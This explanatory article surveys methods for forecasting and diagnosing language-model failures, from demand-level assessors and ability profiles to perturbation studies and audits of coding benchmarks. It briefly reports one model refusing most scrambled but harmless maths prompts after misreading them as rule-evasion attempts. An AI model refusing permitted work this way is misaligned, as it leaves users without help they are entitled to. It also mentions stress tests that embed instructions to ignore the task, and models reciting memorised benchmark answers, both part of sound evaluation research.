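Zhou and colleagues also trained assessors on less information.

| Information about each item | Familiar tasks | Held-out tasks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 demand levels and guessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful of these | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Atypicality, volume and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

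The version in the last row used only GPT-4o's rating of each question's difficulty, from 1 to 5. It still reached an AUROC of 0.70 on held-out benchmarks, compared with 0.75 for the full set of scales. Most of the improvement over guessing on new benchmarks therefore seems to come from knowing roughly how hard a question is. But a single rating doesn't show what makes the question hard, so it is much less useful for explaining a failure.

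The assessor in the third row used none of the 11 abilities or five kinds of knowledge, only whether an item was unusual, long or easy to guess. It did fairly well on familiar tasks but was much less useful on held-out benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues see its success on familiar tasks as a fault in the benchmarks, whose results depend heavily on things they were not designed to measure.

An even simpler method needs no trained assessor. It uses a model's ability profile, which estimates, for each ability, the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time. The method applies the IRT formula to each ability with a discrimination of 1, so an ability of 4.3 and a demand level of 3 give a 79% chance of success. It then combines the 18 chances and the guessability value in an average that gives extra weight to low values, because one serious weakness can make a model fail. The best version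 ranked items reasonably well, with an average AUROC of 0.76, but its calibration error of 0.11 means its percentages are too inaccurate to take literally.

### What an AUROC of 0.75 allows

Suppose a company receives 1,000 questions of a new kind, and its model would get 700 right and 300 wrong. The company wants the model to pass the riskiest questions to a person. The AUROC alone doesn't determine how well this will work, so assume that the assessor's scores for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width.

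With an AUROC of 0.75, the company can set the threshold so that the model declines half of the questions it would have got wrong and 17% of those it would have got right. A person then handles 269 questions, 150 of which the model would have got wrong. The model answers the other 731 and gets 150 wrong, so its error rate falls from 30% to 21%. Giving a person 269 questions picked at random would have avoided only about 81 errors.

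| AUROC | Correct answers lost to avoid half the errors | Error rate on the remaining questions | Questions the model can answer with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 30% | None |
| 0.75 | 17% | 21% | 27% |
| 0.84 | 8% | 19% | 53% |

The last column uses PredictaBoard's measure. With an assessor whose AUROC is 0.75, the model would have to decline nearly three-quarters of the questions to bring errors down to 10%. Such an assessor can help decide which answers a person should check first, but it isn't good enough for a hospital to use the remaining answers unchecked.

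The company also has to choose the threshold before it knows the results. A calibration error of 0.04 is small, but it is an average over many items, so the forecasts for one kind of question could be much further off. Testing the threshold on a few hundred of the company's own questions first would be sensible.

### How strong the evidence is

The demand-based assessor does only slightly better than the fine-tuned assessor on held-out tasks. Scoring 0.81 rather than 0.79 means that it puts about two more pairs in every hundred in the right order. Its advantage is larger on held-out benchmarks, but the assessors it was compared with could have been stronger. GloVe dates from 2014, and averaging its embeddings discards word order. The fine-tuned model had only 8 billion parameters.

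Some of an assessor's success on familiar tasks may come from distinguishing easy benchmarks from hard ones. GPT-4o got 98.9% right on a set of date calculations and 27.2% on a chemistry benchmark. In a test with equal numbers of items from each, a predictor that only recognised which benchmark each item came from would have an AUROC of 0.88, but it would not help a chemist predict which chemistry questions GPT-4o will get wrong. Holding out a whole benchmark prevents an assessor from learning that benchmark's average, which is one reason to take the 0.75 more seriously than the 0.84.

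Even so, some of the 20 held-out benchmarks probably closely resembled benchmarks in the training data, because all 20 came from only nine papers. The items were also cleaner than most real questions. Zhou and colleagues left out benchmarks that required lengthy answers or allowed several correct ones. They then removed items that GPT-4o flagged as ambiguous, subjective or wrongly marked, and items on which two AI graders did not confidently agree. This reduced the collection from 21,996 items to 16,108. The filtering was a reasonable way to get reliable marks, but users can't filter out their own ambiguous questions as easily.

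Another limitation is that all the models date from early 2025 or before. The stronger ones were already hard to forecast on new benchmarks. With DeepSeek-V3's ratings, the AUROC on held-out benchmarks was 0.80 for GPT-4o but only 0.67 for o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard items. The best models still got many level 5 items right, which left few failures to train the assessors on. Forecasting newer models would probably require harder items and scales that go beyond level 5. Zhou and colleagues also did not test agents, whose success can depend on dozens of actions as well as on the initial request.

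Some successes and failures are random and can't be forecast from the question. A model may guess correctly among ten options, or give different answers to the same question on different runs. Two wordings of a question usually have the same demand levels, but a model may get one right and the other wrong. Mistakes in grading answers and rating demand levels add more noise. Zhou and colleagues expect better AI raters and graders to reduce these mistakes, and think a wider range of training items could make forecasts as good for new tasks as for familiar ones, but they have not yet shown this.

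### A model's own confidence

A simpler approach is to ask the model how likely it is to succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut tried this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) with models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked each model to estimate its chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks, and separately had it attempt each task. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most models' estimates were better than chance at separating the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't (AUROC above 0.5), but newer and larger models were generally no better at this. Claude models were an exception and seemed to be improving.

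Barkan and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning in this test because a reasoning model could otherwise have solved the task before giving an estimate. The results may therefore understate what these models can do in normal use.

They also tested whether models learn from their mistakes. Each model was offered nine programming contracts in a row. It could decline a contract, or accept it and gain $1 for success or lose $1 for failure. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average, and perfect judgement would earn 50 cents per contract offered. GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose because it had become more cautious, although it was no better at telling which tasks it could solve.

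Forecasting success is harder for agents because the model learns more about a task as it works. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 actions for each, and asked for a new estimate of the chance of success after every action. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting their answer than after their first action. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

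A model's internal states may predict whether its answer is right better than the confidence it reports. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) asks models to judge whether a program is correct, and tries to predict whether each judgement is right. The model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.57 for gpt-oss and 0.64 to 0.67 for Qwen3-Coder. Predictors that used the model's internal states reached 0.69 to 0.83. When the programming language changed, one such predictor for Qwen3-Coder fell from 0.76 to 0.67, while two others, based on a causal analysis of the model, fell only to 0.73.

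Unlike Zhou and colleagues' assessors, these predictors work after the model has read the program and reached a verdict. They also need access to the model's internal states, which companies rarely give to outsiders. The two studies cover newer models than Zhou and colleagues did, but neither tests whether demand levels can forecast those models' failures.

### The case for publishing item-level results

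Nobody can train an assessor on a benchmark average, such as a score of 71%, because training requires the model's individual successes and failures. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (2023), Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues called on AI researchers to publish results for every item. Outsiders could then look for patterns the original researchers had missed, such as the face classifier's high error rate for darker-skinned women.

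HELM had already released its item-level results in 2022, and some other researchers now release theirs. Pacchiardi and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both did so, and cited the 2023 recommendations as a reason.

For the most widely used models, such records can be hard to find. PredictaBoard took most of its data from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers only models that anyone can download. The only closed models it included were three versions of GPT-4o, with results on MMLU-Pro but not on BIG-Bench Hard. Pacchiardi and colleagues noted in 2025 that good item-level data on leading models was not always easy to find, but that more benchmarks were providing it.

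Developers who worry that later models will train on published test questions could publish the results without the questions. A demand-based assessor does not use the text of a question, so a table with each question's demand levels, its guessability value and a mark for each answer would be enough to train one.

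## Finding the cause of a failure

Researchers can also use a table of demand levels and marks to look for the causes of a model's failures. Zhou and colleagues do this with the ability profiles they also use for forecasting. Another approach is to change only one feature of a question and see whether the model's answer changes.

### How to build an ability profile

Here is how the method works for one model, Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B, and one scale, knowledge of the natural sciences.

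1. Sort the 16,108 items by how much natural science they require.
2. At each level from 1 to 5, keep only the items on which no other demand is higher. An item at level 3 for natural science and level 4 for logical reasoning is left out, because a failure might be due to the reasoning. This leaves 3,785 items.
3. Calculate the model's success rate at each level, and fit a falling S-shaped curve to the five results. The fit also assumes that success drops to zero by level 20, far beyond the hardest items.
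4. Find the level at which the curve crosses 50%. That is the model's ability, which in this case is 4.3.

Zhou and colleagues call the result a characteristic curve. Items that require only one ability would give cleaner curves, but such items are rare.

LLaMA's average on the 3,785 items is 62%. If an evaluator added 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest items, the average would fall below 40%. The success rate at each level would not change, so the curve would stay the same and the ability would still be 4.3. The method also needs no results from other models, unlike factor analysis or IRT.

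The curves for attention and scanning are steep, so a model's ability on that scale fairly sharply separates the items it can do from those it can't. The curves for knowledge of the social sciences are much flatter, so a high demand for that knowledge is a weaker reason to expect failure.

The profiles of the 15 models also show that larger models have more knowledge, and that reasoning models are better at quantitative and logical reasoning and, more surprisingly, at picking out relevant information and understanding people's thoughts.

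### What a profile adds to four scores

DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen did well on GSM8K and badly on OlymMATH Hard. Its profile shows abilities of 4.5 for quantitative reasoning, 4.3 for logical reasoning and 4.2 for learning and abstraction.

The table compares its scores on four benchmarks with the rates implied by a logical reasoning ability of 4.3. The implied rates are a rough illustration. They use the IRT formula with a discrimination of 1, as in Zhou and colleagues' simplest forecasting method, and ignore every demand except logical reasoning.

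| Benchmark | Typical level for logical reasoning | Implied success rate | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1 | 96% | 90.5% |
| OlymMATH Easy | 3 | 79% | 61.8% |
| GPQA | 3 | 79% | 59.1% |
| OlymMATH Hard | 4 | 57% | 13.3% |

The profile correctly implies that the model will do best on GSM8K and worst on OlymMATH Hard, but it makes OlymMATH Hard look much easier than it is. Some of its items reach level 5 on some scales, many are demanding in several ways at once, and a single level probably covers a wide range of difficulty. The profile therefore helps to explain why the model does worse on OlymMATH Hard than on GSM8K, but not why its score is so low.

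A profile is more useful for telling apart failures that look alike. This small distilled model has close scores on OlymMATH Easy and GPQA, but such models tend to be weak in knowledge, which matters more on GPQA. A developer might try giving the model a reference library for GPQA and more training in reasoning for OlymMATH.

Zhou and colleagues also use the profile to argue that lowering the model's quantitative reasoning from 4.5 to 3 would hardly affect its results on GSM8K, whereas lowering it to 1 would affect them greatly. The size of the effect depends on the slope of the curve. With a discrimination of 1, the chance of success on a level 2 item would fall from 92% to 73% if the ability dropped to 3, and to 27% if it dropped to 1, so even the smaller change would matter.

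### Whether the explanation is causal

Zhou and colleagues say that comparing abilities with demands gives "causal explanation and prediction". That claim is too strong, partly because different demands tend to rise together, as those for abstraction and logical reasoning do in their collection. Their method excludes items on which another demand is higher, but keeps those on which another demand is equally high.

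Suppose a model is good at logic and bad at abstraction. It gets 90% of level 4 logic items right when they require little abstraction, but only 30% when they are also at level 4 for abstraction. If 80 of 100 level 4 logic items are also at level 4 for abstraction and the rest require little, the model gets 24 + 18 = 42 right, and its estimated ability in logic will probably be below 4. If only 20 are at level 4 for abstraction, the same model gets 6 + 72 = 78 right, and the estimate will probably be well above 4.

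The estimate therefore depends on the pool of items. Changing the mix of items within a level changes the estimate, but duplicating every level 5 item does not, because the mix stays the same. In their supplement, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the correlations in their collection and may be poorly calibrated when items require several abilities.

They also built a smaller collection of 6,179 items, mainly by removing items with nearly the same demands as others, and the profiles were similar. This is somewhat reassuring, but they designed the smaller collection to cover the same range of demands, so the similarity doesn't show what would happen if the demands were correlated differently.

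A more basic problem is that Zhou and colleagues did not raise one demand of an item while holding the others fixed, or weaken one ability of a model. Their prediction about GSM8K is a calculation from existing results. Demand levels successfully forecast results on new benchmarks, so the patterns are unlikely to be flukes, but demand levels could predict results without causing them.

Ability profiles also can't explain failures that depend on a question's wording, since rewording a question usually doesn't change its demand levels. To investigate these failures, researchers have to vary the wording.

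### Early experiments with controlled changes

In 2022, HELM included two kinds of controlled changes to the input. Its perturbations, such as typing errors, should leave the model's answer the same, while the edits in its contrast sets should change it. A model that ignored the text and always gave the same answer would pass the first test and fail the second.

In the anatomy example, adding typing errors to the questions reduced accuracy. Since the questions were otherwise the same, the typing errors are a much more convincing cause of the drop than a demand level could be. But the result doesn't explain why typing errors make the model less accurate.

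The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, was a more direct search for causes (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023, *Inverse Scaling*). Entrants submitted 99 tasks in a format similar to BIG-bench's, and 11 won prizes. The organisers checked the tasks on unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind so that entrants could not tailor a task to the quirks of one model family. They also had people answer a sample of each task's questions, and these answers matched the official ones at least 98% of the time.

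The organisers proposed four causes:

- **Strong priors.** The model repeats something familiar from training instead of following the prompt. In one task, the model had to copy sentences exactly, including their mistakes, and larger models more often corrected the mistakes.
- **Unwanted imitation.** The model copies faulty reasoning that is common in its training data. The example was a task on *modus tollens*, the rule that if P implies Q and Q is false, then P is false.
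- **Distractor tasks.** The model does an easier task that resembles the real one. For instance, it answers a question as if the word "not" were missing.
- **Misleading examples.** The solved examples in the prompt are correct but suggest the wrong rule. In one task, every example of a good bet had also paid off, so a model could learn to judge bets by their results and not by their odds.

These causes are more useful than a label such as "weak at reasoning" because each suggests an experiment. If strong priors cause the copying errors, for example, models should make fewer of them when the sentence is unfamiliar. But McKenzie and colleagues called them potential causes, and assigned each task to one mainly by examining the tasks and their results.

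When other researchers tested Google's larger PaLM models, performance on several of the winning tasks fell with model size and then rose. On a task about resisting instructions hidden in the input, performance rose and then fell. An explanation for why larger models do worse may therefore not apply to the next model.

### Changed numbers

In GSM-Symbolic, one of the best-known controlled experiments, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K and made 50 new versions of each by changing the names and numbers. All 25 models they tested seemed to do worse on the new versions, which the researchers took as evidence that language models do not really reason.

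In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the experiment with 20 of the models, using a statistical method that accounts for some questions being harder than others and for the 50 versions of each question being related. The drop was statistically significant in only eight models. The other 12 may also have been affected, because with only 100 original questions, each worth one percentage point, the experiment could easily miss a small drop.

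Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions had larger numbers on average, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. The experiment had therefore changed the arithmetic as well as the familiarity of the questions. After Długosz and colleagues adjusted for the size of the numbers, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

They then looked for the cause in each of the eight by changing the format of the solved examples in the prompt. The results pointed to different problems:

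- Microsoft's phi-2 still did worse on the new versions when the examples were reworded, but not when it could write a short program and leave the arithmetic to a computer. This suggests that arithmetic was the main problem.
- Google's gemma-2b still did worse after simple rewording, but not when the format had it list the known quantities first. It may have had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to what.
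- Google's gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, a mathematics model from Mistral, did worse only with the original format. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except that these models were repeating patterns from training.
- Meta's LLaMA-3-8B often gave no answer at all in the new formats, perhaps because it could not follow an unfamiliar format and solve the problem at the same time.

A developer could act on these explanations, for example by giving phi-2 a calculator. But the explanations are tentative, because each depends on a difference being significant in one format and not in another, and the difference between the two formats may itself be due to chance. All the models were also open, with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and most were old by 2026.

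### Changed wording

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) tested newer models on a very simple problem. Each prompt describes a line of people in a jumbled series of statements, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. A second version gives the same information in different words ("Bob is behind Amy"). The test used 200 pairs of prompts at each of nine line lengths, from 4 to 1,024 people.

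At 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original prompts correctly, but it got both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs. In another 32.7%, it got one version right and the other wrong. Both versions have the same answer, so the facts of the problem can't explain why it failed on only one of them.

The second version also put the statements in a new order, so Jiang and Zhai tested order separately. Most of the effect came from the wording. Reordering alone changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points, while also rewording every statement lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and a further 11.2 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

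Average scores can hide the effects of rewording prompts. GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the original prompts and 72.0% on the reworded ones, but across the 1,800 pairs, rewording turned 278 right answers into wrong ones and 314 wrong answers into right ones.

In another test, Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right". GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered "yes" to 78% of the reworded prompts, although "yes" was correct for only half. The new words seem to have biased it towards "yes", which is a more specific explanation than poor reasoning.

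The effect of wording nearly disappeared when a newer model had time to reason. The table shows results for GPT-5.4 on lines of up to 1,024 people.

| Reasoning effort | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, new wording | Pairs with both right or both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% |

The effect appeared again in a separate test with 2,048 people. With high effort, GPT-5.4 scored 94.0% on the original wording and 65.0% on the new wording. Jiang and Zhai don't attribute the failures to length alone, because they had also changed how they presented the problems in this test.

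The experiment also doesn't show that models struggle with long chains of reasoning. The question is always about the two ends of the line, so a single statement is enough to answer it. If Amy is at one end and a statement puts her in front of anyone, she must be at the front. A model that answers incorrectly may have misread a statement or failed to find the right one among a thousand.

### Scrambled text, irrelevant detail and length

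Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, changed AIME problems more drastically. They rewrote each one in 13 ways, such as reversing the word order, mixing in the words of a second problem, or writing the text in a grid. In most cases, they told the model exactly how to recover the original.

| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
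| Qwen3-30B (open) | 47% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B (open) | 53% |

Claude 4.6 Opus's and Nemotron-7B's scores dropped by almost the same amount, but for different reasons. Claude refused most of the prompts with scrambled characters, and Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified them as attempts to get around its rules. Nemotron tried to solve the problems and failed. This difference is clear from the models' answers but not from a table of scores.

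Even the open models' failures have several possible causes. A model may have decoded the text incorrectly, decoded it correctly but solved the problem incorrectly, or run over the limit of 32,000 tokens, which Golikov and colleagues also counted as a wrong answer.

To remove the decoding step, Golikov and colleagues gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and graded only the last. All the open models did worse on a problem when it came after others. The researchers suggest that the earlier work distracts the model. In some open models, 10% to 16.5% of attention (the weight a model gives to each earlier part of the text) in the middle and late layers still went to the earlier problems. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not block that attention to see whether accuracy recovered.

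Irrelevant detail and extra length are hard to study separately, since adding detail makes a prompt longer. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) addresses a similar difficulty with puzzles in which the model must decide whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. The researchers can enlarge the essential part of a puzzle or add irrelevant conditions. This could help settle disputes like the one over the Tower of Hanoi, where larger puzzles require both more steps and, arguably, more reasoning. When a model answers that a solution exists, the researchers also ask for the solution, because a model can seem accurate by answering "yes" too often.

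Another way to look for a cause is to make a change to a question gradually more severe. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) turned the 100 GSM8K questions used to build GSM-Symbolic into 4,473 tests. Six kinds of change leave the answer the same: paraphrase, typing errors, formatting, irrelevant sentences, extra length and conflicting instructions. Each has five levels of severity. A model's "collapse point" is the first level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the original questions, so a model that starts at 90% collapses when it drops below 72%.

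The collapse points differed between models and between kinds of change. GPT-4o mini collapsed on changes to the surrounding context that Gemini 2.5 Flash handled well. All four models collapsed when the prompt included conflicting instructions, such as an order to ignore the problem's wording. They also did badly on a seventh kind of test, in which they should have pointed out that the question rested on an impossible premise.

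The first of these shared weaknesses may not be a failure of reasoning. A user who adds an order to override the calculation may want a different answer, but Golsefid counts only the original answer as correct. The result shows that the added instruction changes the model's behaviour, but the change is a mistake only if the model should have followed the original instruction instead.

### Which older effects have shrunk

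Several effects that were large in 2023 and 2024 look smaller in the strongest models of 2025 and 2026. Golsefid cites earlier research in which formatting alone changed accuracy on one task by up to 76 points, and one irrelevant but plausible clause reduced accuracy by up to 65%. In Golsefid's own tests, the stronger models performed well despite changes to wording, spelling and formatting. GPT-5.4 lost only 3% on Golikov and colleagues' scrambled problems, which are much stranger than a change of format.

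These comparisons are rough because the studies used different questions and changed them in different ways. The older figures are also the largest drops found, while the newer ones are mostly averages. A better comparison would give old and new models the same pairs of questions. Jiang and Zhai came closest when they tested GPT-5.4 on the same prompts and varied only the reasoning effort. Their results suggest that extra reasoning is one cause of the improvement.

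The evidence that changing the numbers causes large drops has also weakened. Długosz and colleagues retested the same old models and found that the effect was less widespread than it had seemed, so improvements in the models do not explain the change.

Some open models still lose about half their accuracy on scrambled text, and even GPT-5.4 gave inconsistent answers about the longest lines of people.

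### Automated descriptions of weaknesses

A controlled experiment needs a possible cause to test, and thousands of failures on a benchmark may suggest dozens. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2025) uses language models to find groups of questions on which a model does badly and to describe what the questions in each group have in common.

1. A language model writes a short description of the skill that each question requires.
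2. A program groups questions with similar descriptions, then divides each group into smaller ones, forming a tree. At the top is the whole benchmark, and at the bottom are single questions.
3. A language model writes a description of each group from the descriptions below it.
4. The program looks for groups in which the tested model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold. If a group's subgroups differ, it continues down the tree to find the weak ones.

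For example, on MATH, a set of competition maths problems, GPT-4o mini got 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements right, but only 49.1% of questions that used trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

Searching many groups of questions will turn up some weaknesses that are only bad luck. Suppose a model's true success rate is 70% on every kind of question, and a benchmark has 50 groups of 20 questions. The model will score 50% or less on about two of the groups by chance. EvalTree does not correct its significance tests for the number of groups searched, so it is important to check the weaknesses on new questions.

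Zeng and colleagues found weaknesses using one part of a benchmark and tested whether they held on the rest. Models generally did badly on the new questions that fell into the weak groups, and the lower a group's score had to be to count as weak, the worse they did. Weaknesses found on MATH also carried over to a set of college mathematics problems, and those found on one set of user conversations carried over to two others.

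The EvalTree paper also tested its method on artificial results with planted weaknesses. EvalTree usually recovered them better than two earlier methods did. This check was useful because nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses.

The strongest evidence comes from a training experiment by Zeng and colleagues, who generated new practice problems aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree had found in a small LLaMA model. Training on these problems improved the model's accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as training on the same number of general mathematics problems. Unlike Zhou and colleagues' profiles, this experiment changed the model. It shows that EvalTree's descriptions of weaknesses are useful for choosing training data, but not that each description identifies the true cause of a failure. For example, trigonometry problems might help because they also give practice in algebra.

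Sometimes the fault is in the scoring. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, EvalTree found that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 ranked below much weaker models on a group of questions labeled as ethical and inclusive communication. Many of these questions were requests for toxic content, and voters had often preferred models that complied over models that refused. The apparent weakness recurred across many questions, but it came from the voters' preferences, not from an inability to communicate.

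### Reading answers and transcripts

Researchers found several of the most convincing explanations so far by reading what the models wrote. They learned that Claude had refused, that LLaMA-3-8B had left answers blank, and that a model in Kazemi and colleagues' tests had turned long logical expressions into Python.

Reading the transcript matters even more for agents, since it can include dozens of actions and their results. If an agent fails to fix a program, the transcript may show that it misread an error message at step 9 and then edited the wrong file at step 12. This is much more detailed than a failed test, and it suggests a remedy, such as clearer error messages.

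But the first visible mistake may not have caused the failure. The agent might have recovered from it, or might have failed later anyway. To find out, a researcher can restart the agent from step 9 many times, with the original message in half the runs and a clearer one in the other half. If the agent succeeds in 20% of runs with the original message and 70% with the clearer one, the message made a large difference. The repeated runs with the original message are needed because an agent that fails once may succeed on a second attempt without any help.

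The agent's explanation of its own action is also only a clue, and it needs the same kind of test because it may leave out what influenced the choice.

A weakness found in one transcript also needs checking on new tasks. A reader could write down the suspected weakness, such as "the agent misreads error messages that mention two files", and ask someone who doesn't know which runs failed to look for it in new transcripts. Zeng and colleagues' evidence that weaknesses recur comes from ordinary questions and conversations, so it may not apply to agents.

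### Testing a suspected cause

These methods are most useful together. Suppose a hospital's model calculates 60% of drug doses correctly, and most of its errors involve long patient records. An ability profile might suggest that the model is weak at attention and scanning. An automated grouping might describe the failures as "finding a patient's weight in lengthy notes". Both results suggest that record length causes the errors, but longer records may also belong to sicker patients, whose doses are harder to calculate.

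The hospital could take a random sample of long records and remove the irrelevant pages while keeping every fact needed for the dose. If accuracy rises from 60% to 85%, the extra pages were causing many of the errors. If it stays near 60%, the errors probably come from the calculation or from gaps in medical knowledge. The sample should include records on which the model succeeded, because retesting only its failures would make almost any change look helpful.

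Even a clear result would apply only to that model, that setting and records like those in the sample. The hospital should repeat the test when it changes the model or its reasoning effort, because something that causes many errors under one setting may cause very few under another. If the extra pages do cause errors, it would take another experiment to find out whether the model overlooks the patient's weight or uses someone else's.

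## Comparing benchmark scores with results in use

Moving from a benchmark to real work can change the task, the grading (who decides whether a result is good enough, and by what rule) and the setting, which includes the model's tools and the people working with it. When a hospital tries a model on its own patient records, all three change, because the cases, the standard for a good answer and the staff are its own. If only one of the three changes, a gap between the score and the results has a fairly clear cause, but in most studies at least two change.

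### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of AI programming from 2024 until early 2026. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug report and the project's code, and writes a patch to fix the bug. The patch succeeds only if it passes automated tests that are hidden from the model.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the tests reject correct patches, and models have seen some of the answers in training.

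The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It chose 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a test that required details missing from the problem description. For example, one test fails any patch that does not create a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the description.

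The 59.4% applies only to these hard problems and amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The research group Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of problems were flawed, though it now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its website page, *SWE-bench Verified*. If correct patches could never pass on those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models were already close to that.

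To find out what models remembered, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. For some problems, all three could recite the original fix or exact details of the description. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the setting from the software's later history. A score of 80.9% therefore does not show whether memorised answers raised it more than faulty tests lowered it.

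OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but that about 30% of the problems were broken. Some tests were too strict, and others were so lax that an incomplete patch could pass. The model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed some of the broken problems.

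These audits concern grading mistakes. Even a patch that deserves to pass the tests may not be good enough to use, because maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, also care about things the tests don't check. In a trial published in March 2026, four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told where they came from. The problems and patches were the same as in the benchmark, so only the grading changed.

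The maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests. Sometimes the reason was untidy code, but some patches broke other parts of the project or did not fix the fault. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of a set of human-written patches that the projects had adopted. The researchers therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a rate of 34% counts as 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points below their test scores on average.

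The trial is good evidence that test pass rates overstate how often a first attempt is ready to use. It is weaker evidence about what the models can do with feedback, which a human programmer would normally get and use to revise the patch. The newest model in the trial was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be different for current models.

### FrontierCode

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tries to include the maintainers' standards in its grading. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for the first version, basing them on projects they maintain and spending over 40 hours on each. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes grading that combines hidden tests with a maintainer's checklist. The checklist covers whether the patch works, whether it breaks anything else, and whether it follows the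 project's conventions.

FrontierCode 2.0 came out in October 2026 with 132 tasks, which Cognition keeps private so that models can't learn the answers. A patch that fails any essential check scores 0. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran every task three times and reported 46% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42% for GPT-6 Astra. The best score in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) was 49.1%, from Claude Fable 5.2.

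The gap between 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 46% cannot be attributed to stricter grading alone, because the tasks and models also changed. FrontierCode is still a test in which the agent works alone and nobody replies to its patch. Its grades are also predictions of what a maintainer would decide, since maintainers write the rules beforehand and do not review each patch. Cognition reports that FrontierCode's first version wrongly passed far fewer patches than SWE-Bench Pro did. Having maintainers review a sample of the graded patches, as in the March trial, would check the grades more directly.

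### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects that somebody once paid for, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and people judge whether its result is at least as good as the professional's. Both the task and the grading therefore differ greatly from those of an exam-style benchmark. The setting is only partly realistic, because there is no client to answer questions or ask for changes.

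In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on about six of the projects, or 2.5%. By then, leading models had been scoring above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard for months. In November 2026, Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The table compares these results with the same models' scores on the Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests. The index scores come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the firm's October results.

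| Model | Remote Labor Index | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | First place, at about 62 or more |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% | 59 |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 21% | 57 |

The index and the freelance projects give a similar ranking, with Fable 5.2 first and the other two models close together. But someone who knew only that Fable 5.2 was a few points ahead of Opus 5.5 on the index would hardly have guessed that it could complete twice as many projects.

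One possible reason is that a project requires many things to go right. Suppose it takes 20 steps, a mistake in any of them spoils the result, and mistakes are independent. An agent that gets 92.5% of steps right will complete 21% of projects, and one that gets 95.7% right will complete 41%. A gain of about three points per step would therefore nearly double the number of projects completed. This is only an illustration. Fable 5.2 may instead be especially good at the kinds of work in the Remote Labor Index, or Anthropic may have given it better tools.

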